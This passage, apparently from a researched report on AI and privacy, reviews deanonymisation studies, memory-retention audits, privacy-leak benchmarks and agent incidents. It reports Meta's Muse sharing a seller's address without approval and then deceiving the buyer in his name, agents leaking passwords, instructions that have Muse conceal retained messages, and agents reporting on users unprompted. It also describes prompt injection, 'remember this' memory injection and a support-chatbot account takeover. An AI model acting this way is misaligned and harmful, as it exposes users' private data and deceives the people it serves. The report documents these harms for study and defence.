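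Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, nearly double the 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. The rate was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for those who had not posted there. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time on the recent public texts.

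The model seems to have identified these people because it had seen their other writing during training. Desai and colleagues asked it to rate how familiar each reviewer's name was. It identified the author of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and of none by people it rated as unknown. Deleting old posts would not change a model already trained on them.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked an agent built on the older GPT-4.1 to list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the right name 1.2% of the time when the agent had no database of journalists' earlier work to consult, and 78.1% of the time when it had one. A person who has never published under her own name is therefore much safer from this method, though the facts she mentions may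 still identify her.

An assistant's provider already has a database of its users' writing. Some people try to stay anonymous by using a service that forwards their messages without account details. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider could match those messages to its older records. The researchers' system linked at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50–75% of about 30 users of coding assistants. It did so for at most 10% of users in groups of several hundred or more from WildChat, a collection of general conversations with OpenAI's models.

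In both tests, the researchers allowed the system to wrongly recognise up to 10% of people who were not in the records. The WildChat result is therefore weak evidence of a practical threat, because if half of the anonymous users were not in the records, false recognitions could be as common as correct ones. The coding result is more worrying, but it comes from very few people, and programmers may be easy to match because they return to the same project for weeks.

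### How far the results apply to other people

Most of the people in these tests had left a lot of information about themselves online. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their names, and the people in the Reddit histories test had each written at least 200 comments over at least three years. Someone who opens an account to ask one question about a divorce gives a system much less information to use.

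In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) show how much the choice of subjects could affect identification rates. They generated 822 invented interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. The best systems identified about 48% of these people. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and could confirm only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers did not know who the real interviewees were and may have missed some who could be identified. Even so, 48% would be a poor estimate of the risk to an ordinary interviewee.

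Occupation also affects how easily someone can be identified. Lermen and colleagues tried their web agent on 33 scientists from the same collection who had discussed their past research, and judged that it had identified nine. Scientists publish papers under their own names, often about the projects they describe in interviews.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for the general public. They expect their rate of false identifications to apply more reliably, since a cautious system should not guess more often about ordinary accounts. That is plausible, but their tests did not include people who change details about themselves to mislead a reader. The recall figures may also be too low, because models have improved since the study and a determined attacker could combine its method with the recognition of writing style that Desai and colleagues found.

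Misidentification can also do harm. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right person appeared in the search results but the model did not choose them. In 82% of those cases, it named a specific wrong person. Unlike a researcher, an employer or a stalker has no correct answer to check against, only the name the system produced and its stated confidence.

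## Audits of what AI assistants remember and forget

The profiling experiments used records that researchers had already collected. How far their results apply to an AI assistant depends on what the assistant stores about its users, and on whether users can see and erase it. Providers describe this in help pages, but outsiders cannot check the descriptions against what is on the providers' servers. One group of researchers has instead asked real users for copies of their data, and another has invented users and told their life stories to five assistants.

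### Memories donated by ChatGPT users

The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used that right to study ChatGPT in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 80 participants, nearly all from Europe or the United States, requested their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donated the files. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

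The files include a log of the tool that ChatGPT uses to write, update and delete saved memories. The researchers searched the log for confirmed updates and traced each one to the message the user had just sent. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people. In the conversations that produced them, about one message in eleven led to an entry.

The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "save" to see who had started each entry. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request, so the researchers attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT. A keyword search can miss requests phrased differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam". The search terms listed in the paper are also all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the search missed four out of every five requests, ChatGPT would still have started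 about 80% of the entries.

OpenAI's rules permit this, but the 96% figure means that even saved memories, the older of ChatGPT's two forms of memory, were mostly not dictated by users.

According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's rules bar ChatGPT from storing details such as a user's race, religion or health unless the user explicitly asks. The researchers gave the GDPR's definitions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had it label every memory entry. It found personal data in 28% of entries and "special category" data, the GDPR's term for more sensitive matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation, in 7%. Health was the most common special category, and 35% of participants had some health information in memory. One entry, in Italian, recorded that the user had rheumatoid arthritis.

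About 140 entries (7%) were labelled as sensitive, but the keyword search found only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned sensitive data, about 60 sensitive entries would have been made without one. This suggests that ChatGPT did not follow OpenAI's rules, but the labels are not very reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. If they found both kinds of data as often as GPT-4o did, always answering "no" would have matched more than 80% of their judgements. The 28% and 7% figures are best treated as rough estimates.

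The 28% figure is probably too low under the GDPR. The law counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, and every memory belongs to somebody's account. GPT-4o seems to have applied a narrower test, counting only entries that mention a name, an occupation or something similar.

The researchers also looked for psychological information, meaning what someone wants, intends, feels, believes, knows or perceives. They found it in 52% of entries, and on this measure the model agreed with human labellers 93% of the time. Nearly three quarters of these entries recorded "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Only about one in seven, or 7% of all entries, recorded an emotion.

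Some entries, however, were very revealing. One noted that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. Another recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. That note covers the person's health, finances and dependence on the product, which would make it valuable to anyone who wanted to sell them something.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories were grounded in what users had said, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, including earlier memories. It falls to 47% when each memory is compared only with the message that led to it. A high overlap does not mean that a memory is true, since "the user is allergic to nuts" and "the user is not allergic to nuts" share almost all their words.

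A better test had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When a user asked for bands like Nirvana, for example, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. About 180 entries received the lowest two ratings, nearly three for each user with any saved memories. Some of these may be accurate, because ChatGPT took them from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see.

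ChatGPT's saved memories were therefore mostly a record of what people had typed, plus a modest amount of inference. The log covers only saved memories, so this may not hold for the newer synthesis of past chats. The participants were heavier users than most, and people who strongly object to sharing their chats presumably did not volunteer.

### Five assistants and two invented users

A donated file contains only what the provider puts in it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) looked for memories that users cannot see by testing free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Replika, a companion chatbot. The researchers invented two people and gave each 83 attributes, from a passport number to a history of self-harm. Where they could, they chose rare values, such as an uncommon illness in a young adult, so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them.

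Software then played each invented user in conversations with the assistant. In ordinary conversations, the user revealed the attributes while asking for help with tasks such as writing an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In another set, the user pasted in a document containing phrases such as "remember this", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. This second set tested whether text in a document could make the assistant store information when the user had not intended it to.

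They looked for the attributes by reading the memory page, if the product showed one, asking what the assistant remembered about the user, and asking about each attribute by name. They also tried indirect requests, such as a task that required the attribute or an urgent demand to complete a sentence. The whole study took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

The table shows how many of the 83 attributes appeared at least once after ordinary conversations. The researchers had already deleted the chats, so the results should reflect memory that persists after deletion.

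| Assistant | On the memory page | When asked about each attribute | By any of these methods or a general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 81% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 59% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 34% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 31% |

The gap between visible and actual memory, which the paper's summary gives as around 20%, is 21.2 percentage points in the results. This is the average difference between the table's first two columns of figures. The relative gap is larger, because the memory pages showed only about half as many attributes as the questions recovered.

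Results also varied widely between products around this average. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of what they remembered. ChatGPT displayed a long list, but it left out much of what ChatGPT could recall. Claude's page showed as many attributes as direct questions recovered, although not exactly the same ones.

Pasting in text with memory phrases such as "remember this" raised the share of attributes found from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. The rise was smaller for Gemini and ChatGPT, and Replika's share fell. Claude stored no identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, after ordinary conversations, but it stored half of them after the pasted text. Copilot's memory page, which had been empty, showed 40% of the attributes after the pasted text. The page may list mainly what the software treats as requests to remember, while other details are stored where the user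 cannot see them. The finding also matters for security, because a stranger could put "remember this" in an email that someone later pastes into an assistant.

These percentages are based on two invented people and would be a poor guide to how much an assistant knows about a typical user. Few people mention their credit score, blood type and criminal record within a couple of weeks of opening an account. The attributes are also not independent tests, because most categories were discussed in a separate conversation, and saving that one conversation could add the whole category. That may be why Claude stored the fewest attributes overall but every financial one.

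The threshold for this count was also low, because one correct answer was enough for an attribute to count as stored. ChatGPT reached 81% on that measure but gave the right value in only 35% of its replies to questions about individual attributes.

### After deletion

Jarin and colleagues then used each product's user controls to delete the stored memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five assistants still disclosed something. The table shows how often the assistants correctly answered direct questions about an attribute after only the chats were deleted, and after the memories were deleted too.

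| Assistant | Ordinary conversations: chats deleted | Ordinary conversations: memories deleted too | Pasted text: chats deleted | Pasted text: memories deleted too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% | 27% | 46% | 28% |
| Replika | 26% | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| Copilot | 25% | 24% | 33% | 2% |
| Gemini | 10% | 0% | 21% | 8% |
| Claude | 10% | 1% | 19% | 5% |

Deletion worked fairly well for Claude and poorly for ChatGPT and Replika. Gemini did well even though its option to delete memories was unavailable during the test, so the researchers could only delete chats.

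Deleting Copilot's memories made almost no difference after ordinary conversations but removed nearly everything after the pasted text. The same control should not work so differently in the two cases. The test used only two invented users, so one deletion that failed or ran late could have produced this pattern. The ranking of the five products is therefore much less certain than the finding that information could survive deletion.

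Guessing probably doesn't explain that finding. An assistant might guess someone's relationship status, which has few possible values, but it is very unlikely to guess that a user has ulcerative colitis or that the US government has approved her H-1B work visa. ChatGPT disclosed both after deletion. Replika continued to reveal mental-health conditions and, in one set of tests, suicidal thoughts.

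The test does not establish whether deletion had failed or was just slow. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's help pages allow a memory summary to survive for 30 more days after a user deletes the chat behind it. If so, two days was too short a wait. The same delay might explain some of ChatGPT's hidden memory, because a summary of the deleted chats could still have been in use when the researchers asked their questions.

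A regulator would treat a documented delay in deleting data differently from a broken delete control. The difference matters less to someone who deletes a conversation about leaving her husband because he sometimes uses her laptop, since she needs the assistant to stop mentioning it that same evening.

### Muse and the request to forget

In December 2026 Mila, a research institute in Montreal, announced two tools for examining agents' memory, which it had developed with funding from Mozilla. The announcement, WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, refers to an investigation that autumn which found that a personal agent's "Forget" function hides messages from the user without erasing them. It does not name the agent or the investigators.

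The most likely source is Time's October report on Meta's Muse, but it describes a different fault. Time found that asking Muse to forget something does not necessarily erase the message in which the user mentioned it. Muse's internal instructions include the line "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible".

Meta's reply did not address that line. A spokesperson told Time that users control how much access Muse gets and "can always tell it to 'forget' specific things it's learned". Read narrowly, this is consistent with what Time found, since Muse could remove a fact from its notes without deleting the message. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to delete both the memory and the chat. Muse users are less likely to delete the message as well if Muse has been instructed not to mention it. The instruction shows what Meta wanted Muse to do, but not how often Muse complied.

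If a message containing a forgotten fact remains, Muse might also relearn that fact, because it updates its notes every hour from the chats, messages and emails it has read. Time does not report that this happened, and Meta may have built in a way to prevent it.

Some information also leaves the user's virtual computer. The instructions direct Muse agents to share lessons from their interactions, such as when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told Time it uses these lessons to improve the product and does not pass them directly from one user's agent to another's. If a user asks her Muse to forget a conversation, she probably cannot take back any lessons from that conversation that Meta has already received.

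### Memories in outgoing email

Hidden or undeleted memories become more serious when an assistant can act. Jarin and colleagues tested this with Gemini, the only one of the five assistants that would send an email by itself in their experiments. Its memory was fully switched on and held details from the pasted documents. They gave it prompts designed to bring out particular attributes, then checked the recipient's inbox. They counted a leak only if the email contained an attribute that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation, so long-term memory was the only likely source.

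Gemini disclosed the attribute in 31.9% of the tests. Over the whole experiment, 59 of the 83 attributes reached the recipient at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and treatment after a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport numbers had a leakage rate of only about 10%.

In terms of contextual integrity, the user told her assistant about the miscarriage while asking for help, and the assistant passed the information to someone outside that exchange. It did not reliably withhold the information, even though the fact was sensitive and the recipient had changed. Protection seems to have worked best for information with a recognisable format, so it does little for people whose secrets are written in ordinary sentences.

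The experiment shows that private facts can pass from Gemini's memory to a third party. The 31.9% figure does not estimate how often this happens in everyday correspondence, because the researchers were trying to cause leaks, tested one product, and used memories belonging to the same two invented people. Estimating the rate in normal use would require tests with ordinary errands.

### The limits of testing from outside

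If an assistant reveals a rare fact after its user has deleted everything, some copy has survived. If it does not, the copy may be gone, or a different question might have revealed it. When Jarin and colleagues asked Copilot directly for an invented user's date of birth, it said it did not know, but it revealed the date in reply to an indirect request. In the ordinary-conversation test, Gemini answered no direct questions correctly after deletion, but indirect prompts drew out the right answer 2.9% of the time. Providers suggest that users ask an assistant directly what it remembers, but this is the weakest of these methods for checking.

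Information can also remain in storage after the assistant can no longer use it. *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a forensic tool from the Georgia Institute of Technology that recovers deleted conversations from AI apps running on the phone itself. In one experiment, the tool recovered 26 facts that a user had shared, while the original chat session could access only 14. Investigators need access to the phone's data to use the tool. The result does not show that deleted chats with ChatGPT or Gemini can be recovered in the same way, because those chats are on company servers, where outsiders cannot run such a tool.

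The existing methods could achieve more if combined. Volunteers could mention a few rare, invented facts to their assistants, request a copy of their data and then ask about the facts. If an assistant recalled a fact that was missing from the file, that would show the file was incomplete. The volunteers could then delete everything and test again after two days and six weeks to distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion. Asking the same questions from new accounts that were never given the facts would show how many right answers were guesses.

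Such a study would be difficult to keep up to date. Jarin and colleagues had to leave out xAI's assistant, Grok, because its defences against automated use blocked their software. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their memory features during the study. OpenAI began rolling out its stronger memory system in June 2026, as the tests started, so results from that summer may not describe the current product.

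Providers can make outside checks easier. Time could examine Muse's instructions because Meta lets users open the files on their agent's virtual computer, which most providers don't allow. The Mila project offers a standard form for providers to state what their systems store, where they keep the data, who can see them and what users can delete. WebWire notes that this information is currently scattered across privacy policies, technical documents and promotional pages. A completed form would give auditors specific claims to test, though it would not prove that those claims were true.

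Researchers who can only talk to an assistant cannot find out whether employees have read a user's memories, whether backups contain them, or whether those memories have already influenced the training of a later model. They also cannot tell why information survived deletion, which might be because of a bug, a delay or a deliberate policy. Answering these questions requires access to the provider's servers and internal records, which a regulator or a court can demand but an outside researcher cannot.

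## Tests and incidents of agents acting on personal data

Gemini's leaks into outgoing email happened in an experiment with invented users. By autumn 2026, people were reporting that agents had passed on real personal data, and researchers had begun to measure how often agents share more than a task needs. Some of these disclosures are accidental, some are caused by outside attackers, and some are intended by whoever set up the agent.

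### The keyboard sale

In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Meta's AI agent Muse handle the sale as an experiment, according to Associated Press' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, describes what followed. A buyer called Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse answered at once, agreed a price and sent him Robb's address. Several hours later Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and sent a message to say he was there. The reply from Robb's account was "yep I'm here!", but Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. Usman gave up after 20 minutes. Muse later apologised in Robb's name for getting "tied up".

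Robb and Meta disagree about permission. Robb says he entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a standing setting let Muse reply to Marketplace messages, and that Robb expected it to ask again before anyone visited. David Singleton, who works on Muse, wrote that in the similar reports Meta had looked into, Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission. In *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, Constantin (2026) reports Robb's claim that Muse did not ask him about this sale until the buyer had turned up.

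Both men could be right, since Singleton was describing earlier cases. Muse is supposed to seek approval for sensitive actions and carry on with low-risk tasks the user has already authorised, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Answering a buyer's questions looks like a low-risk task, but telling the buyer where to collect the keyboard could reveal the user's address.

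Muse's statement, "I never asked for consent," is weaker evidence than it seems, because a language model explaining a mistake produces a plausible explanation from the text available to it, which may include an angry user's complaints. The messages between Muse and Usman, which the Guardian reviewed, are much better evidence.

In terms of contextual integrity, the sender was Robb (through Muse), the recipient was a buyer, the subject was Robb and the information was his address. All of this is normal for a Marketplace pickup, but the transmission principle was not met. A seller gives out his address once he has decided to meet a particular buyer at a time when he will be in, and Robb had not decided this. A filter that stopped Muse from sending addresses would have prevented the visit, but also every legitimate pickup.

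The claim that Robb was at home deceived Usman, who thought he was writing to Robb the whole time. That is a different sort of wrong, which a theory of privacy does little to explain. The case involved little memory or inference, because Robb had typed the address into the system himself. An agent that made the same mistake with access to ten years of email could disclose much more.

### Bank balances in a company chat

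*Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reported in October that a chief executive, Shane Mac, had connected an agent product called Grok Bot to his bank account. His balances and spending then appeared in his company's Slack chat. Ancell attributes the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer.

SpaceXAI had advertised this arrangement in *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), which explains that the bots share a computer, sign in to the tools their users already have and remember conversations. This makes sense for a team of agents working on one job, but it also removes a barrier that people rarely think about. A person's bank and workplace chat are normally separate apps with separate passwords, and nothing passes between them unless she copies it.

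Mac's bank could properly send his balance to an agent that helped him with his money, but the information then reached his colleagues, who had no need for it. Muse's buyer at least needed an address to collect the keyboard. Jarin and colleagues point to a similar risk when several people share one assistant account, since the others may still be able to retrieve one person's earlier conversations.

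Muse faces a more serious allegation. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading an investigation by several US states into reports that Muse profiled its users and showed people other users' bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). The investigation does not establish that the reports are true. If they are, the data passed between strangers rather than between one man's own agents. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts. This shows that agents have access, but not that they have misused it.

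Withdrawing an agent's access to personal data gives only limited protection, because the agent may already have seen the data. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) cites Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, who says that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in its whole transaction history within seconds. Similarly, a user can stop an OpenAI dot and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but this does not automatically delete what the dot has already received.

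### From cases to rates

Robb's case shows that a consumer product can send a stranger to its user's home without the user knowing. The public cannot calculate how often this happens because it has no count of the failures or of the tasks.

Relying on publicized incidents can make these failures seem rarer or more common than they are. A user is likely to notice a buyer outside the door, but may never find out that an agent added a needless diagnosis to an email. Failures that are noticed also attract more attention than successes. Robb has an audience and a good story, while people whose agents sold their keyboards without trouble had little reason to post about it.

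Even if only one in 100,000 of Muse's roughly 4 million weekly users had an experience like Robb's in a given week, there would be about 40 cases that week. A typical user could still go for years without one.

### Benchmarks of appropriate disclosure

Researchers who write the test tasks themselves can count both the tasks and the failures. They mostly want to test judgement. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, explains that ordinary access control decides who may see which data. That is not enough for an agent that may read a medical file and also send email, because the agent still has to decide whether anything in the file belongs in the email.

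*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with persistent memory reveal personal information inappropriately. It used invented users with more than 100 attributes each and set tasks for which some attributes were essential and others inappropriate. One task is to apply for a bank loan, for which the user's medical history is inappropriate. *CIMemories* reports violation rates of up to 69% of attributes for leading models. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, warns that further training for helpfulness can make the problem worse. For example, a model trained this way may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

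AgentDAM, a 2025 benchmark by Arman Zharmagambetov and colleagues, tests whether agents disclose or use private details unnecessarily while completing tasks on websites. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the task itself contains the sensitive details, and AgentDAM counts any use of them as a leak. This rule is simple to score, but it ignores who receives the details, one of the five parameters of contextual integrity.

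*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) specifies who may receive which information. Its 936 tasks span eleven applications, including Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and PayPal, all filled with invented data. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks her agent to send an engineering manager an update on job candidates. The agent finds what it needs in a shared document and some emails. It also finds a note that one candidate disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour during a background check. The manager has no authority to see this note, but an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included it in its email.

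To decide what was private, the researchers asked a model to judge each item from the viewpoints of people who were strict, moderate and relaxed about privacy, and kept only items on which all three agreed. They also checked each case against a privacy law and made sure the agent could finish the task without the protected details. In a sample of 157 "private" labels, a human reviewer agreed with 94%.

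The table shows results for nine of the twelve agents, each a pairing of a model with a surrounding program.

| Model | Surrounding program | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
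| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 95.5% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Models that were good at the tasks did not necessarily protect personal data. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed almost all of the tasks but leaked data in almost all of them. The program running the model also matters. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher under OpenClaw than under Claude Code.

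Guo and colleagues reworded ordinary requests to make oversharing more likely. The coordinator originally asked for a short summary, while the reworded request asked for a complete update that used the source's wording. They then kept only the tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. These figures, including the 94% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, therefore do not show how often agents leak private data in everyday errands.

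This selection can greatly change the measured leakage rate. In an invented example, the trial agent attempts 10,000 tasks and leaks on 200, which become the benchmark. A second agent leaks on 90 of those 200 and on 10 of the other 9,800. It therefore leaks on 45% of the benchmark tasks but on 1% of all the tasks.

Comparisons between agents are more informative than the rates themselves, but the selection of tasks can affect the comparisons too. The trial agent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so the tasks may be especially hard for other OpenAI models, which could share its weaknesses.

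Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked data at least once in five runs on 46% of the tasks. If every run of every task had carried the same 32.5% chance of a leak, that figure would have been about 86%, so the leaks were concentrated in particular tasks. Still, some tasks that produced no leak in the first run produced one later. One successful trial is therefore a poor reason to trust an agent with a weekly job.

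The agents were best at protecting information with a familiar label. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Gemini showed a similar pattern in the email test. But some of the leaked preferences may be harmless, since the human reviewer thought it appropriate to tell hotel staff about some guest preferences that the benchmark had labelled private.

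Goel and Gurevych reached a similar result with different tasks in *Capable but Careless* (2026). They tested fifteen agents in a simulated workspace of six apps, and twelve leaked data in more than half of the scenarios. Several of the agents that were best at completing tasks were among those that leaked most often. Goel and Gurevych also chose scenarios harder than typical use, and they say their leak rates should be used to rank agents, not to estimate real-world risk.

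*PiSAs* (2026), the benchmark closest to the Slack incident, tests a single system of agents that serves several users. Many of the failures involved information that belonged in the task but reached a user who should not have seen it.

An agent might also disclose something it had inferred, such as the diabetes of the man who asked about thirst and running shoes. AgentCIScope does not test this, because its protected facts are all written in the data. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents MemJoin, a benchmark for such latent risks across sessions.

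### Hostile text

In the benchmarks above, the agents leaked personal data while trying to do what their users wanted. An attacker can also make an agent work against its user.

Ordinary programs are designed to keep their instructions separate from the data they process. Agents blur that line (Krebs on Security, 2026). The user's request and a stranger's email share the model's context window, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which text it should follow. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An agent that follows instructions in the email could look up information the user never asked for and send it elsewhere. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent is already signed in.

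The danger is greatest when an agent has access to private information, can communicate over the internet and reads untrusted text. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* quotes the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination. Useful errands, such as the television refund, often require all three.

Gadget Review describes a test in which the mathematician Hannah Fry and others gave an agent access to a credit card and various accounts. The agent posted passwords and entire chat histories to a WhatsApp group and a public website, despite explicit instructions never to share them. The test shows that telling an agent to keep a secret is a weak defence.

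Attackers who can talk to an agent directly may not need to plant any text. In June 2026 hackers said they had broken into prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the accounts' email addresses. Techdirt's *Whoops* (2026), which quotes 404 Media's report, notes that the claims coincided with takeovers of several well-known accounts, including that of the Obama White House. The explanation of how the accounts were taken over comes from the hackers.

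Average leakage rates are a poor guide to the danger from attacks. An attacker can look for the conditions that make an agent fail and recreate them, rather than waiting for an ordinary task to go wrong. Even if a hostile email worked on only one agent in 1,000, sending it to a million users would produce 1,000 victims.

### Agents that report on their users

An agent can also disclose information because the organisation that set it up wants it to. Jeong and colleagues found in June 2026 that some workplace agents report on their users without being asked, and that most can be set up to do so.

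Reporting of this kind is sometimes justified. A hospital might want an agent to alert a manager if someone tries to copy patient records, and staff who know about the arrangement may well accept it. The agent would break their expectations if it told the same manager that a nurse had asked for help with a job application, because the nurse did not expect her request to be passed on.

The remedy depends on the cause. Meta can change how Muse arranges pickups, and a provider can try to block a known attack. But only the employer's own policy or an outside rule can stop a disclosure that the employer has chosen, because the product is doing what its customer wants. When an agent reports something without being asked, the cause is less clear, since the employer may not have chosen it and no outsider caused it. The most likely explanation is the provider's training of the model.

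Outsiders often cannot tell whether the cause was a fault, an attack or a setting, because any of them could produce the same message in a company's Slack. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a human supervisor may see only an agent's final output, even if the important event was an earlier step, and that another organisation may control the logs. Mac knew that his colleagues could see his bank balance, but an employee whose agent writes privately to her manager may not know that it has disclosed anything.

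## Documented use by governments, employers and advertisers

Governments, employers and advertisers collected personal data long before language models existed, and all have reasons to want it analysed. Many published warnings describe what AI would let them do. There is less evidence of what they have actually done, but it includes the US military's purchases of data about Americans and surveillance operations that Anthropic found among its own users.

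### Buying data instead of seeking a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended that reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies avoid the requirement by buying data, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains. They read *Carpenter* as covering only records that the government compels a company to produce. A purchase typically works like this:

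1. A woman installs a free app and lets it use her location.
2. The app's maker sells her location records to a data broker, a company that trades in personal information.
3. The broker combines them with records from other apps and offers access to customers.
4. An agency buys access. No judge reviews the purchase, and nobody tells her about it.

The Defense Department has acknowledged that it buys commercial data but has not disclosed how much. Journalists and members of Congress have supplied some details. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency was receiving smartphone location data that covered devices in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access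 to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing history.

US intelligence agencies have a lot of discretion over how they treat the data they buy. Under a 2024 policy framework, each agency decides for itself whether a dataset is sensitive, for instance because it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information, and which safeguards to apply.

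### Searching and joining the data

Agencies joined datasets before language models were available. Software like Palantir's Gotham typically links records that share an identifier, such as a phone number. If one database lists a phone number with a name and another lists the same number with locations, the software can connect the name to the locations. An anonymous forum post that contains no identifier is much harder for it to link.

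A language model could fill that gap. Suppose an agency has bought phone location records and a large collection of forum posts, and an analyst wants to know who is organising a protest.

1. The model reads the posts and picks out writers who seem to be organisers, including some who never use the word "protest".
2. It notes what each writer has revealed. One is a nurse who keeps bees and lives near a particular railway station.
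3. It compares those details with public profiles and finds a named nurse who fits.
4. Ordinary software searches the location records for a phone that spends its nights near that station and its days at her hospital.
5. The model writes a summary of her movements and the people she meets.

Just Security suggests that an analyst could ask a model which people in a dataset are likely to protest against ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. This example is hypothetical, and no public document shows that the Pentagon has run such a search. The steps are realistic, though, because Lermen and colleagues' system matched anonymous accounts to named profiles in much the same way.

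Errors accumulate when each inference depends on the one before. If identifying an organiser, matching a profile and matching a phone are each done correctly 90% of the time, all three will be right in only about 73% of cases, assuming the errors are independent. The analyst sees the results combined in one fluent summary, and may face worse consequences for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one. The person described may end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

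AI that could read everything an agency collects would remove an old limit on mass surveillance. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that after Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's bulk collection in 2013, the agency struggled to show Congress any successes. Its best example involved an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. The agency had collected far more than it could analyse. Ball also offers a hypothetical in which the FBI uses hundreds of AI personas to infiltrate protesters' chat groups.

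### Data collected for foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages Americans send them. Agencies have adopted stricter procedures for intercepted messages than for bought data because the messages include what people said, whereas bought data consist largely of metadata, such as where a phone was and when. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models could weaken three of these procedures.

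| Procedure | How it protects Americans | How a language model could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
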